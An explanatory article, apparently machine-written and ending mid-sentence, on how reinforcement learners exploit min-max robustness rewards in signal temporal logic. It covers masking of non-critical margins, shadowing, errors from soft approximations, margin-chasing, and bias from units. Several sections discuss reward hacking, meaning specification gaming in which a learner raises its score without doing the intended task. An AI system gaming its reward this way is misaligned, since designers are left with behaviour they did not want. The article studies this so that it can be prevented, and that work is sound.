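# How learners exploit min-max robustness in temporal logic rewards, and the measures designed to replace it

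## Signal temporal logic and robustness as a reward

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car or the distance between a robot arm and a wall. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004, and engineers use it to check recorded or simulated behaviour against such requirements. A behaviour can also be scored against an STL formula by its robustness, a number that measures how far the behaviour is from breaking the formula or from meeting it. Researchers in robotics and control now use this score to train controllers, which sometimes raise it in ways the task's designer did not want.

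The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a learner (a physical robot or a program in a simulator) observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations. Over many attempts, called episodes, an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The designer specifies the task mainly through the reward, so if the reward describes the task poorly, the policy tends to fit that poor description.

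### How a formula describes a task

An STL formula states a condition on a signal, which here is a list of measured values, one set for each time step. Formulas are built from predicates, which are conditions on the signal at one moment, such as "speed above 0.5". The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine predicates into larger conditions. The temporal operator "always", written G[a,b], requires a condition to hold at every step from a to b steps ahead, and "eventually", written F[a,b], requires it to hold at one or more of those steps. Operators can be nested. For example, G[0,12] F[0,4] (in the blue region) means that at every step from now to 12 steps ahead, the signal must be in the blue region then or within the next four steps. STL also has an "until" operator, for conditions that must hold until something else happens.

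Take a robot gripper that has to reach a goal within four steps and stay clear of an obstacle the whole time. Let g be its distance from the goal and o its distance from the obstacle, both in metres. If "reach" means coming within 0.2 metres and "clear" means staying at least 0.5 metres away, the task becomes

F[0,4] (g ≤ 0.2) ∧ G[0,4] (o ≥ 0.5)

A designer who writes this has said nothing about how to move the arm. The formula only separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones.

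### The min-max score

The usual way to turn such a formula into a number comes from Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, who reworked an earlier measure by Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. It starts from margins. Any predicate can take the form f(x) ≥ 0, and its margin at a given step is simply the value of f there: positive when the signal meets the condition, negative when it misses. For g ≤ 0.2 the margin is 0.2 − g. The score ρ of a whole formula at time t then follows from the scores of its parts:

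- for a predicate, ρ is the margin at time t;
- for "not φ", ρ is the score of φ with its sign reversed;
- for "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two scores;
- for "φ or ψ", ρ is the larger of the two scores;
- for G[a,b] φ, ρ is the minimum of the scores of φ from t+a to t+b;
- for F[a,b] φ, ρ is the maximum of the scores of φ from t+a to t+b.

Donzé and Maler derive these rules from ordinary true/false logic, writing "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. The minimum of two such values is then "and", the maximum is "or", and a minus sign is "not". Min-max robustness keeps these rules but replaces the +1 or −1 for each basic condition with a real-valued margin. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) still states the rules in the same form.

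Suppose the gripper makes the following five-step run.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal, g | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Goal margin, 0.2 − g | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Distance to obstacle, o | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Obstacle margin, o − 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.1 at step 3. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.3 at step 2. "And" takes the smaller of these two, so the run scores 0.1. Only one of the ten margins in the table, the goal margin at step 3, determines the score. That time step and predicate together are the critical point of the run.

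The order of minimum and maximum depends on how the designer nests the formula. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use the example of requiring a value s to eventually lie between 5 and 10, on the trace 11, 6, 7. Because "and" is nested inside "eventually", each step is first scored by the smaller of 10 − s and s − 5, which gives −1, 1 and 2. "Eventually" then takes the maximum, 2. Both 6 and 7 meet the requirement, but 7 scores higher because it is closer to the middle of the range.

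### What a positive score guarantees

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the run violates it. This property, called soundness, holds because the minimum of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are, and the maximum is positive exactly when at least one is. The sign is therefore correct at every layer of the formula, from the margins up. The treatment of zero is a convention, and Donzé and Maler count a run that scores zero as satisfying the formula.

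The size of the score is also meaningful. Donzé and Maler show that if a run scores r, changing every margin at every step by less than the absolute value of r cannot change whether the run satisfies the formula. When every number in a list changes by less than some amount, the list's minimum and maximum also change by less than that amount, so the final score cannot cross zero. Engineers therefore read the score as how much disturbance a run can tolerate. The gripper run above scored 0.1, so it would still count as a success even if sensor noise or a small push altered each distance by up to 9 centimetres.

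Two limits on this reading matter when the score becomes a reward. The first is that the score depends on units, because the theorem covers disturbances to the values of the predicate functions, which may differ from disturbances to the raw signal. Converting 0.2 − g ≥ 0 from metres to centimetres multiplies the margin by 100 without changing the task. In a formula that mixes distances with angles or gripper openings, the choice of units therefore helps determine which part sets the score.

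Min-max robustness also doesn't measure how much delay a behavior can tolerate. A gripper that reaches its goal just before the deadline can score the same as one that arrives early, although a slight delay would make the first one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate measure, time robustness, for such shifts in time.

Soundness also applies only to individual runs, so it does not guarantee anything about the average over many runs, which reinforcement learning maximises. For example, a policy that scores 0.1 in every run always satisfies the formula, while one that scores 2.0 in three runs out of ten and −0.5 in the other seven violates it in most runs. Yet the second policy has the higher mean, 0.25 against 0.1. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, do not optimise expected robustness and use the score only to evaluate and compare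 finished policies.

### Why researchers made the score a reward

The obvious reward for a task written in logic is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other. But an untrained policy almost never satisfies a demanding formula, so nearly every episode returns 0 and the algorithm has almost no differences in reward to learn from. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compared this true/false reward with robustness. A simulated robot moving on a grid had to enter a blue region and a green region every four time units, over an interval of twelve. They trained one policy on each reward, using the same algorithm and 1,200 episodes per policy. The policy trained on the true/false reward satisfied the formula with probability 0 and had a mean robustness of −0.6432. The policy trained on robustness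 satisfied it with probability 1 and had a mean robustness of 0.1052.

Jones and colleagues attribute the gap to near misses. A run that almost alternates between the two regions on schedule gets nothing from the true/false reward, just like a run that wanders about. Under robustness, the near miss gets a less negative reward, which they call "partial credit", and the algorithm can learn from it. Robustness also helps when no policy can satisfy the formula, because it still favours the policy that comes closest, while the true/false reward is the same for every policy.

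This evidence concerns learning from a limited number of episodes. Jones and colleagues point out that, with unlimited episodes, the true/false learner should be at least as likely to satisfy the formula as the robustness learner. On an easier task, reaching a blue region and then staying out of blue regions for a few steps, both policies succeeded with probability 1 after 300 episodes. The experiment therefore supports using robustness to guide the search, but it does not establish that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one a designer would pick.

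*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) proposed robustness partly as an answer to reward hacking, in which a learner exploits faults in its reward. The paper borrowed an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), in which a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may learn to make messes first. Li and colleagues argued that hand-made rewards allow this because nothing ensures that a policy with a high reward meets the specification. A formula states the specification exactly, and a positive robustness score means that a run has met it.

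Li and colleagues used truncated linear temporal logic, a close relative of STL that uses the same minimum and maximum but does not require a time window on every operator. In simulation, a three-joint arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. One alternative to the robustness reward gave 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. Another was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by grid search. The tuned sum did about as well as robustness on this task, but robustness did considerably better on a harder task, visiting three goals in a fixed order. The first alternative gave rewards too rarely to produce a useful policy.

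Li and colleagues graded every policy in that comparison by its robustness, which only one of the learners had trained on, so the comparison could not have exposed a fault in robustness itself. Their experiment on a physical robot is better evidence. A Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread in a toaster without touching the toaster or the table, and open its gripper only once it had reached the slot. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper.

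The argument lasted for some years. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) still presented temporal logic as a way researchers had addressed reward hacking. The argument is now of historical interest, because later work found faults in the robustness score that a learner can exploit.

Robustness depends on the whole run, so Li and colleagues could give it as a reward only once, at the end of an episode, while most reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward that depends on the current state. Jones and colleagues addressed this by adding the last few steps to the state, but Bozkurt and colleagues object that the extended state becomes too large to handle for tasks with long time windows. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) describes another option for use mid-episode,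 an interval that is certain to contain the final score.

### Specification gaming

Reward hacking is also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For a learner trained on a score, this means the score rises while the behaviour moves away from what the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is at fault from cases where the learner finds a bug or gap in its environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In most exploits of min-max robustness, the reward is at fault, and the usual remedy is to change which behaviour is rewarded.

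Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of an unhackable reward in 2022, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates it. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the one that would express the designer's real aim. Under this demanding standard, the proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

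Gaming is easy to confuse with a failure to learn, because the designer sees a robot doing the wrong thing in both cases, but the training record shows the difference. When a learner games its reward, its score rises while its real performance stalls or falls, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log the real task measures separately from the training reward. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the policy trained on a true/false reward had failed to learn, because it did badly and its reward, which was exactly the designer's criterion, was also at zero. More practice or a better algorithm may well cure a failure to learn, but it can make gaming worse. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts experiments from 2022 in which Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward,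 which dropped sharply past a certain level of capability.

With a weighted sum of distances, a policy can collect a high total in a run that breaks the task. Li and colleagues were right that a formula fixes this, since a run with positive robustness cannot break the task. But the formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that do not. The robustness score also ranks the runs within each group, and the designer did not specify that ranking, which results from the minimum, the maximum and the choice of units. A learner that maximises the score may therefore neglect everything except the critical point, because changes elsewhere do not affect the score (masking), or keep enlarging a margin that is already larger than the task needs (margin-chasing).

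## What the minimum and maximum hide from the learner

The score of a run is the margin of one predicate at one time step, called the critical point, no matter how many minimums and maximums are nested in the formula. The sign is reversed if an odd number of "not"s apply to that predicate. Changes to the other margins in the run are masked, meaning they don't affect the score, unless they make a different point critical.

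### The critical point

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a procedure for finding the critical time. It starts at the outermost operator and works inwards. At "and" it follows the part with the lower score, at "always" it goes to the step where the inner formula scores lowest, and at "eventually" it goes to the step where the inner formula scores highest. It stops when it reaches a predicate. If several steps tie, the paper's software takes the earliest.

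The procedure has to work through every nested operator to the signal value that sets the score, as their example of G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0) shows. This formula requires that, from every moment between 0 and 10, x reaches zero or more between one and three time units later. In the signal they plot, the inner formula scores lowest at time 2, but x at time 3 sets the overall score. Lowering x slightly there reduced the overall score from 0.6 to 0.54.

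The derivative of the score is 1 with respect to the critical margin (or −1 under an odd number of "not"s) and 0 with respect to every other margin, so a small change in any other margin leaves the score the same. This holds as long as no two margins tie for the critical position and the change is too small to make another margin critical.

The gripper run described earlier would still have scored 0.1 if the arm had passed within 0.6 metres of the obstacle at every step, or if it had swung away from the goal right after step 3.

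Measuring requirements on different scales can make masking worse. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes a robot whose position, on a scale of 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, on a scale of 0 to 100, must exceed 30. With the robot at position 6, the score is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100, so a learner would get the same reward for a full battery as for one that barely meets the requirement.

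### Two pairs of example traces

Two pairs of short traces, based on signals from Mehdipour and colleagues, show what the score leaves out. Each trace lists margins for one predicate.

| Trace | Formula | Margins | Min-max robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | always, five steps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flat | always, five steps | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Long stay | eventually, four steps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
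| Brief touch | eventually, four steps | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |

The uneven trace and the flat one have the same minimum, so they get the same score, even though the uneven trace has five times the margin at four of the five steps. The long stay and the brief touch also score the same because their maximums are equal, although the long stay meets the condition at every step and the brief touch at only one.

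### What a learner can neglect

When a task requires a signal to reach a region at some point, min-max robustness can score a brief visit as highly as a long stay. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a signal that must lie between 1 and 3 at some point in the next ten steps. The largest possible margin is 1, at the middle of the band, so any signal that passes through 2 once gets the top score. Staying in the band longer or reaching it sooner does not raise that score.

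Mehdipour and colleagues saw the same thing when they planned a robot's path with an exact optimiser. The robot had to wait in its starting area, visit one region between steps 6 and 10, visit another between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle. The optimiser found two paths with the maximum robustness of 1. On these paths, the robot reached its best position in each region at only one step, the last the formula allowed (step 10 for the first region and step 15 for the second). No learning was involved, so poor exploration or too little practice can't explain the result.

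One could answer that "eventually" requires no more than this. A designer who wants the robot to stay can specify that, as Haghighi and colleagues do in a task where a vehicle has to reach a region within four seconds and remain there for two. They argue for changing the score because reaching a condition early and holding it is desirable "in many control applications", which is a claim about what designers usually want but leave out of the specification. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, are less convinced, and describe the wish to arrive sooner and stay longer as "not necessarily true" of a given task.

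After one violation, further violations also leave the score unchanged unless one is deeper than the first. Suppose the gripper comes 0.2 metres too close to the obstacle at one step, so that its run scores −0.2. It can stay 0.2 metres too close for the rest of the run and still score −0.2. Because "and" takes the smaller of the two scores, the arm could even stop 0.4 metres from the goal, where the goal margin is also −0.2, without lowering the score.

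Training setups can let a learner prolong a violation without lowering its robustness score. In 2017 work on policy search, Li and colleagues let a simulated car drive through an obstacle during training and penalised it according to how deep it went. They found that the car learned more easily this way than when contact brought a fixed penalty and ended the episode. But the robustness formula for that task takes the minimum clearance over the run, so a car that clips the obstacle gets the same safety score as one that drives along inside it at the same depth. Li and colleagues did not report cars driving along inside the obstacle.

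The minimum can also make a good policy harder to find. When several parts of an "and" are tied for the lowest score, improving only one of them doesn't increase the reward. If three conditions all score −0.5, raising one to −0.1 leaves the minimum at −0.5, and the minimum rises only when all three improve. If a random change to the policy has a 50% chance of improving each condition, independently of the others, it raises the score one time in eight with three tied conditions and about one time in a thousand with ten. A change that improves nine of the ten but slightly worsens the other lowers the score.

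Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem, and they tested it on a simulated robot that had to visit each of two circular regions at least once every four seconds. The robot started midway between them, about 0.71 from each centre, and each region had a radius of 0.2, so both margins began at about −0.51. A robot that shuttled between its starting point and one region would have done half the task but scored −0.51, the same as a robot that never moved.

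Varnai and Dimarogonas compared min-max robustness with their own score, in which improving any one of several equal conditions raises the total, a property they call shadow-lifting. The learning algorithm simulated variations on the current controller and moved towards those with the lowest cost, which combined control effort with a penalty for negative robustness. Among successful runs, those using the new score found a satisfying controller 20 to 25% sooner.

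However, the new score was less reliable when learning began without guidance towards the right solution. 60% of its runs found a feasible solution, compared with 84% of the 25 min-max runs. With weak initial guidance, every run succeeded under both scores. So in this experiment masking slowed learning but didn't prevent it, and the score that removed masking led more unguided runs to a solution that the robot's motors could not carry out. The experiment covered only one small task, and the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

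### Indifference and exploitation

If a reward does not separate good behaviour from poor behaviour, which one the learner ends up with depends on chance or on some other penalty, such as one for energy use. If the reward is higher for the poor behaviour, training pushes the learner towards it, and a better algorithm gets there faster. Such exploitation has occurred in practice, with one simulated swimmer scoring well without moving forward.

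The long stay and the brief touch get the same score. A penalty on effort would break the tie in favour of whichever takes less effort, which is probably the touch for a vehicle that has to brake in order to stay. But exact ties are rare with real-valued margins. A run with a margin of 0.6 at one step and −0.5 at the other three scores 0.6, while a run with a margin of 0.5 at all four steps scores 0.5. A learner can therefore gain reward by giving up a long stay for a slightly deeper touch, which is exploitation if the designer wanted the stay.

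When the score is a minimum over time, extra violations of equal depth don't change it, and many shallow violations score higher than one that is a little deeper. For example, a run at −0.2 for all five steps scores higher than a run at −0.25 for one step and 0.5 for the other four. That ranking may suit a designer who worries about the depth of a collision. But if the designer worries about time spent in a forbidden zone, such as how long a machine is exposed to heat, a learner that follows the ranking is exploiting the reward.

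Shadowing only makes the reward insensitive to conditions other than the lowest-scoring one. A learner gains nothing by leaving those conditions poorly satisfied, and to earn the highest possible score, a policy must bring every condition up to at least that score. The learner fails because the reward gives too little guidance during training, and more exploration can fix this.

### Softening the minimum and maximum

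Many researchers replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, mainly for computational reasons. The slope of min-max robustness jumps whenever the critical point moves to another step, which hinders methods that improve a policy by following the slope. Exact methods add yes-or-no variables for the choices in the formula, and computing time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. The 15-step planning problem above needed 70 of them.

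The usual approximation, log-sum-exp, replaces the maximum and minimum of m numbers a₁ to aₘ with

max ≈ (1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

min ≈ −(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. Exponentials magnify differences, so the largest number dominates the first sum and the smallest dominates the second. As k grows, both formulas approach the true maximum and minimum.

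The slope is now smooth because every margin has some influence. The derivative of the softened minimum with respect to margin aᵢ is e^(−k·aᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. These weights add up to 1 and shift gradually as the margins change. When all the margins are equal, so are their weights, so softening relieves the shadowing problem at an exact tie. But a condition that improves alone soon loses its weight. With three conditions at −0.5 and k = 10, raising one of them by 0.4 raises the softened score by only 0.04.

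The two "always" traces show how the choice of k works out.

| k | Weight on the critical step of the uneven trace | Softened score, uneven trace | Softened score, flat trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | −1.20 | −1.51 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.093 | −0.061 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.100 | 0.084 |

At k = 1 the influence is well spread, but both scores are far below zero, even though both traces satisfy the formula. At k = 10 the flat trace's score is still negative. It turns positive only when k exceeds about 16, and by then the critical step of the uneven trace has more than 99% of the weight. For these traces, no value of k gives both a reliable sign and a reward that responds much to the other steps.

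The same concentration occurs under "eventually". For the brief touch at k = 10, each of the three steps outside the region has a weight of about 0.00005. The long stay scores higher, 0.64 against 0.50, but a learner that starts from the brief touch gains almost no reward by moving one of the outside steps slightly closer to the region. Mehdipour and colleagues ran a path optimiser on the softened score, with k = 10, for a task that required visiting two regions in turn. As the score improved, the path came to enter each region at a single step, as it did under the exact score.

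Results from learning experiments also encourage designers to choose large values of k. Li and colleagues compared several values in the car experiments and found that larger ones gave faster convergence and higher average robustness, until the function was no longer smooth enough to help. They measured the results in unsoftened robustness, so the comparison favours approximations close to it.

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, explain where the sign errors come from. The softened minimum never exceeds the true one and can fall short of it by up to log(m)/k. The error is largest when all m numbers are equal, which is why the flat trace does so badly. The softened maximum errs in the opposite direction by up to the same amount, which is more serious in a reward. If a robot spends four steps just outside its goal region,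 with a margin of −0.1 each time, its softened "eventually" score at k = 10 is about +0.04, a positive score for a task it never completed.

A designer can guard against this by requiring the softened score to exceed the largest possible error, not just zero. Gilpin and colleagues instead replaced the softened maximum with an average of the margins whose weights grow exponentially with the margin. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a positive score again guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. They kept the log-sum-exp minimum, so a satisfying run such as the flat trace can still score below zero and be rejected.

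### The case for the minimum

For safety requirements, the worst moment is often the one that matters. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus its peak speed in that time. One simulated run peaked at 119.6 and scored about 0.4, while another peaked at 120.2 and scored about −0.2. How slowly the car went earlier does not affect whether it broke the limit, and a score that gave credit for the slower driving could hide the breach.

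They wanted to find failures, and the critical point is useful for that. They had a language model propose throttle and brake settings, simulated the result, and reported the robustness back to the model. Of the prompts they compared, the best overall gave the model the critical time and the signal's values at that moment, in addition to the variable names and sampled outputs.

For "always" requirements, the minimum also ranks runs by how large a disturbance they can withstand, in line with Donzé and Maler's theorem. By this standard, the uneven and flat traces should tie. Both still satisfy the requirement under any disturbance that lowers each margin by less than 0.1, and both violate it if a larger disturbance hits the last step. The uneven trace has extra margin at the other four steps, but this does not protect the last step, where its margin is smallest.

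This argument considers the worst possible disturbance, and it is less persuasive when disturbances are random. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of a push that lowers the margin by 0.2. The uneven trace fails only if a push comes at its last step (a 10% probability), while the flat trace fails if a push comes at any step (about 41%). An engineer who has to plan for an adversary or certify a hard limit has good reason to treat the two traces as equal, but one who expects occasional gusts of wind should prefer the uneven trace.

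The defence also assumes that the worst reading is real. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) scores video clips against queries such as "a car is always visible", using detectors that may give a very low reading when something briefly blocks the view. With a minimum, one such frame would determine the score of the whole clip. *LogSTOP* instead averages the readings over short windows and combines all the windows, so a single bad frame counts for less.

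For "eventually", the disturbance argument holds only in part. If a disturbance lowers every margin equally, the long stay and the brief touch both fail once the drop exceeds 0.5. But a drop of more than 0.5 at only the first step makes the brief touch fail, while the long stay still has three good steps. Mehdipour and colleagues make this point in favour of scores that count every step, though their argument covers only "eventually". The maximum measures how well a run withstands a disturbance lasting the whole time window, but misses the protection a longer stay gives against a brief one.

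## Pushing the margin beyond what the task needs

Under min-max robustness, a run that already satisfies its formula can still get a higher reward by enlarging its critical margin. The reward rises with the margin at the same rate whether the margin is −0.3, 0.01 or 40, even though any margin above zero means success. An algorithm that maximizes the reward therefore keeps enlarging the margin for as long as it can.

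A penalty on effort limits this growth, but it does not make the learner stop near the requirement. Suppose a runner's speed v must always exceed 0.5 metres per second, and the designer subtracts an energy cost of c·v² from the robustness. At a steady speed the reward is

v − 0.5 − c·v²

which is highest at v = 1/(2c). With c = 0.1 the best speed is 5 metres per second, ten times what the task needs. With c = 2 it is 0.25, which violates the formula. The threshold has no effect on the best speed, because subtracting 0.5 lowers the reward of every speed equally. If the designer raised the requirement to 3 metres per second, training would aim for exactly the same speed as before.

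Mehdipour and colleagues define an objective of this kind, robustness minus a weighted cost, and require the robustness to be positive. This requirement excludes a runner that is too slow but still allows one that is ten times faster than the task requires.

### Formulas with and without a ceiling

A predicate is bounded if its margin has a largest possible value. The gripper's goal condition is a distance of at most 0.2 metres, and a distance cannot be negative, so the margin is never more than 0.2. The requirement that a height h lie between 0.7 and 1.3 joins two predicates with "and", but it is bounded too. Its margin is the smaller of h − 0.7 and 1.3 − h, which is at most 0.3, at the middle of the band. If a predicate is unbounded, such as "speed above 0.5" or "at least 0.5 metres from the obstacle", only physical limits cap the margin.

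One bounded part is enough to put a ceiling on an "and", because the minimum can't exceed any of its parts.

| Speed | Height | Score for "speed above 0.5" | Score for "speed above 0.5 and height between 0.7 and 1.3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

The height band in the formula stops the score from rising at speeds above 0.8. Without it, the score would rise with speed indefinitely. Some tasks have only an unbounded requirement, such as that a simulated runner reach a speed of 0.1.

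An "or" formula has a ceiling only if every part has one, because the formula's margin is the largest of its parts' margins. "Always" and "eventually" have the same ceiling as the formula inside them. "Not" can remove a ceiling. For example, the margin for being inside a region is limited by the region's size, but the margin for being outside it grows with distance.

Robustness in the gripper task therefore cannot exceed 0.2, and the arm gains nothing by staying more than 0.7 metres from the obstacle. If the designer kept only the obstacle condition, the best policy would be to move as far from the obstacle as the arm can reach.

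A ceiling also explains why the exact optimiser in the 15-step planning problem stopped at a robustness of 1. One region the robot had to visit was 2 units wide, so no point in it was more than 1 unit from the nearest edge.

Below the ceiling, the learner still tries to increase its margin. Any height between 0.7 and 1.3 satisfies the formula in the table, but the score rises as the height approaches 1.0. This does little harm if the middle of the band is a good height, but it can waste effort if the designer meant the robot to move freely within the band.

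### Units decide which margin grows

In the earlier robot example (position above 5 out of 10, battery above 30 out of 100), a robot at position 6 with battery 80 has margins of 1 and 50. The learner can raise the score by moving forward, and can use up a lot of battery before this lowers the score.

Mehdipour and colleagues respond by rescaling every signal to between −1 and 1 and halving the resulting margins. The table shows the margins for two states of the robot on both scales.

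| Position | Battery | Raw margins | Raw score | Rescaled margins | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 1 and 50 | 1 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.05 |

A robot that has driven to the end of its range and nearly exhausted its spare battery scores five times as high as the more balanced one on the raw scale, but lower after rescaling.

When the robot violates both conditions, the battery tends to set the score instead. At position 4 with a battery level of 20, the margins are −1 and −10, so the score is −10. A learner would get no reward for moving towards the required position until the battery level reached 29. The score therefore tends to depend on the predicate with the larger numbers when both conditions fail, and on the one with the smaller numbers when both hold.

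Li and colleagues encountered this problem in their toaster experiment, where the gripper opening ranged from 0 to 100. They rescaled the gripper conditions by hand to match the others. They warn that without this step a learner may optimize only one part of the task, and they leave automatic rescaling to future work. Rescaling also requires a known range for each signal, and the result depends on the range chosen. If the designer assumed that the robot could travel to position 100 instead of 10, the rescaled position margin would shrink by a factor of ten.

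### Average robustness and the chance of success

A policy that often fails can have a higher average robustness than one that never fails. Suppose policy A has a margin of 0.1 in every run, while policy B has a margin of 2 in 70% of its runs and −1 in the other 30%. Policy B averages 1.1, so training on average robustness favours it. It would still be favoured if it succeeded in only 37% of its runs.

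Large margins make the conflict worse because a few runs with very high scores can offset many failures. If a bounded part of the formula capped every score at 0.2, policy B would average −0.16 and policy A would have the higher average.

Jones and colleagues offer a proof that the two aims can coincide. It covers "eventually" formulas and assumes, among other things, that robustness tends to rise as the system gets closer to the satisfying states or deeper among them. They conclude that, under these assumptions, the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest probability of success. But their argument holds the depth of the successful runs and the severity of the failures fixed while the probability of success changes. Moving from policy A to policy B changes the depth of the successes as well as their frequency, so the argument doesn't rule out a preference for B.

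A larger margin still improves reliability when movement is noisy, because a robot deep inside a region is less likely to drift out than one near the edge. Jones and colleagues use this to explain why their two policies did about equally well on the easier of their tasks. Mean robustness was 0.23 for the policy trained on the true/false reward and 0.26 for the one trained on robustness.

The largest margin does not always give the most reliable behaviour. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a path through two square regions with sides of 1, so the margin could not exceed 0.5. The plan that maximised the softened min-max score reached this limit by passing through the centre of each region at a single step. When they added random noise to the controls, a robot following this plan violated the formula in 58% of runs. A plan that spent more steps in each region failed less often.

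In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) treated the two aims as separate problems and trained a policy for each. Their simulated agent moved on a grid and went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. In one task, it had seven steps to reach the region where x and y both exceeded 4. In the other, it had to visit each of two separate cells within every two-step window.

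| Task | Aim in training | Probability of satisfaction | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner region | Probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Reach the corner region | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Keep visiting two cells | Probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Keep visiting two cells | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

In the corner task, a trained policy pushed its margin beyond what the task needed. A cell just inside the region has a margin of 0.5, and the cell in the far corner of the grid has a margin of 1.5. The averages imply that the agent trained to maximize the probability of satisfaction usually stopped just inside the region, while the agent trained to maximize robustness went on to the corner. Aksaray and colleagues note that the robustness agent tended to head for the deepest state in the region. The formula set no upper limit on the margin, so only the edge of the grid stopped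 the agent. The extra distance did no harm here because the corner was four diagonal moves from the start and the agent had seven moves.

In the other task, each region was a single cell and the agent's position counted as the centre of its cell, so every successful run scored 0.5 and no larger margin was possible. Training on robustness still produced more successes after 2,000 episodes, which Aksaray and colleagues attribute to partial credit for near misses. Neither task required a choice between depth and reliability, so these results don't show how a learner would choose between policies like A and B.

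*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers two objectives for making runs tolerate delay. The first is the probability that a run tolerates a delay of at least δ steps, where the designer chooses δ. It gives no extra reward for tolerating longer delays. The second is the average of the lowest robustness across all delays up to δ, which still rewards larger margins.

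### When the learner is paid at every step

Deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy with a neural network, usually maximises the sum of rewards given at every step, often with less weight on later ones. A designer can fit robustness to this format by computing it from the current state or the last few states and using it as the reward at each step. The learner then maximises accumulated margin, which can favour different behaviour from maximising the robustness of the whole trajectory.

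Suppose a runner's speed must stay above 0.5 for five steps. A runner at a steady 0.6 has a margin of 0.1 at every step, so its robustness is 0.1 and its summed margin is 0.5. A runner that goes at 2.0 for four steps and 0.2 for one violates the requirement and has a robustness of −0.3, but its summed margin is 5.7. Summing removes masking because every step counts, but it also lets the learner offset a violation with large margins at the other steps.

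Jones and colleagues avoided the sum, but they had to modify Q-learning to do it. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state as the reward now plus the best value obtainable later. For "eventually" formulas, they took the maximum of these two terms instead of adding them, and they updated the estimates only at the end of each episode. This stays closer to the original score.

Aksaray and colleagues kept ordinary Q-learning and changed the reward. They started from the log-sum-exp approximation, which contains a sum over time, and dropped the logarithm in front of it. Each term of the sum then serves as the reward for one step. With r as the robustness of the inner formula over the last few steps, the reward is

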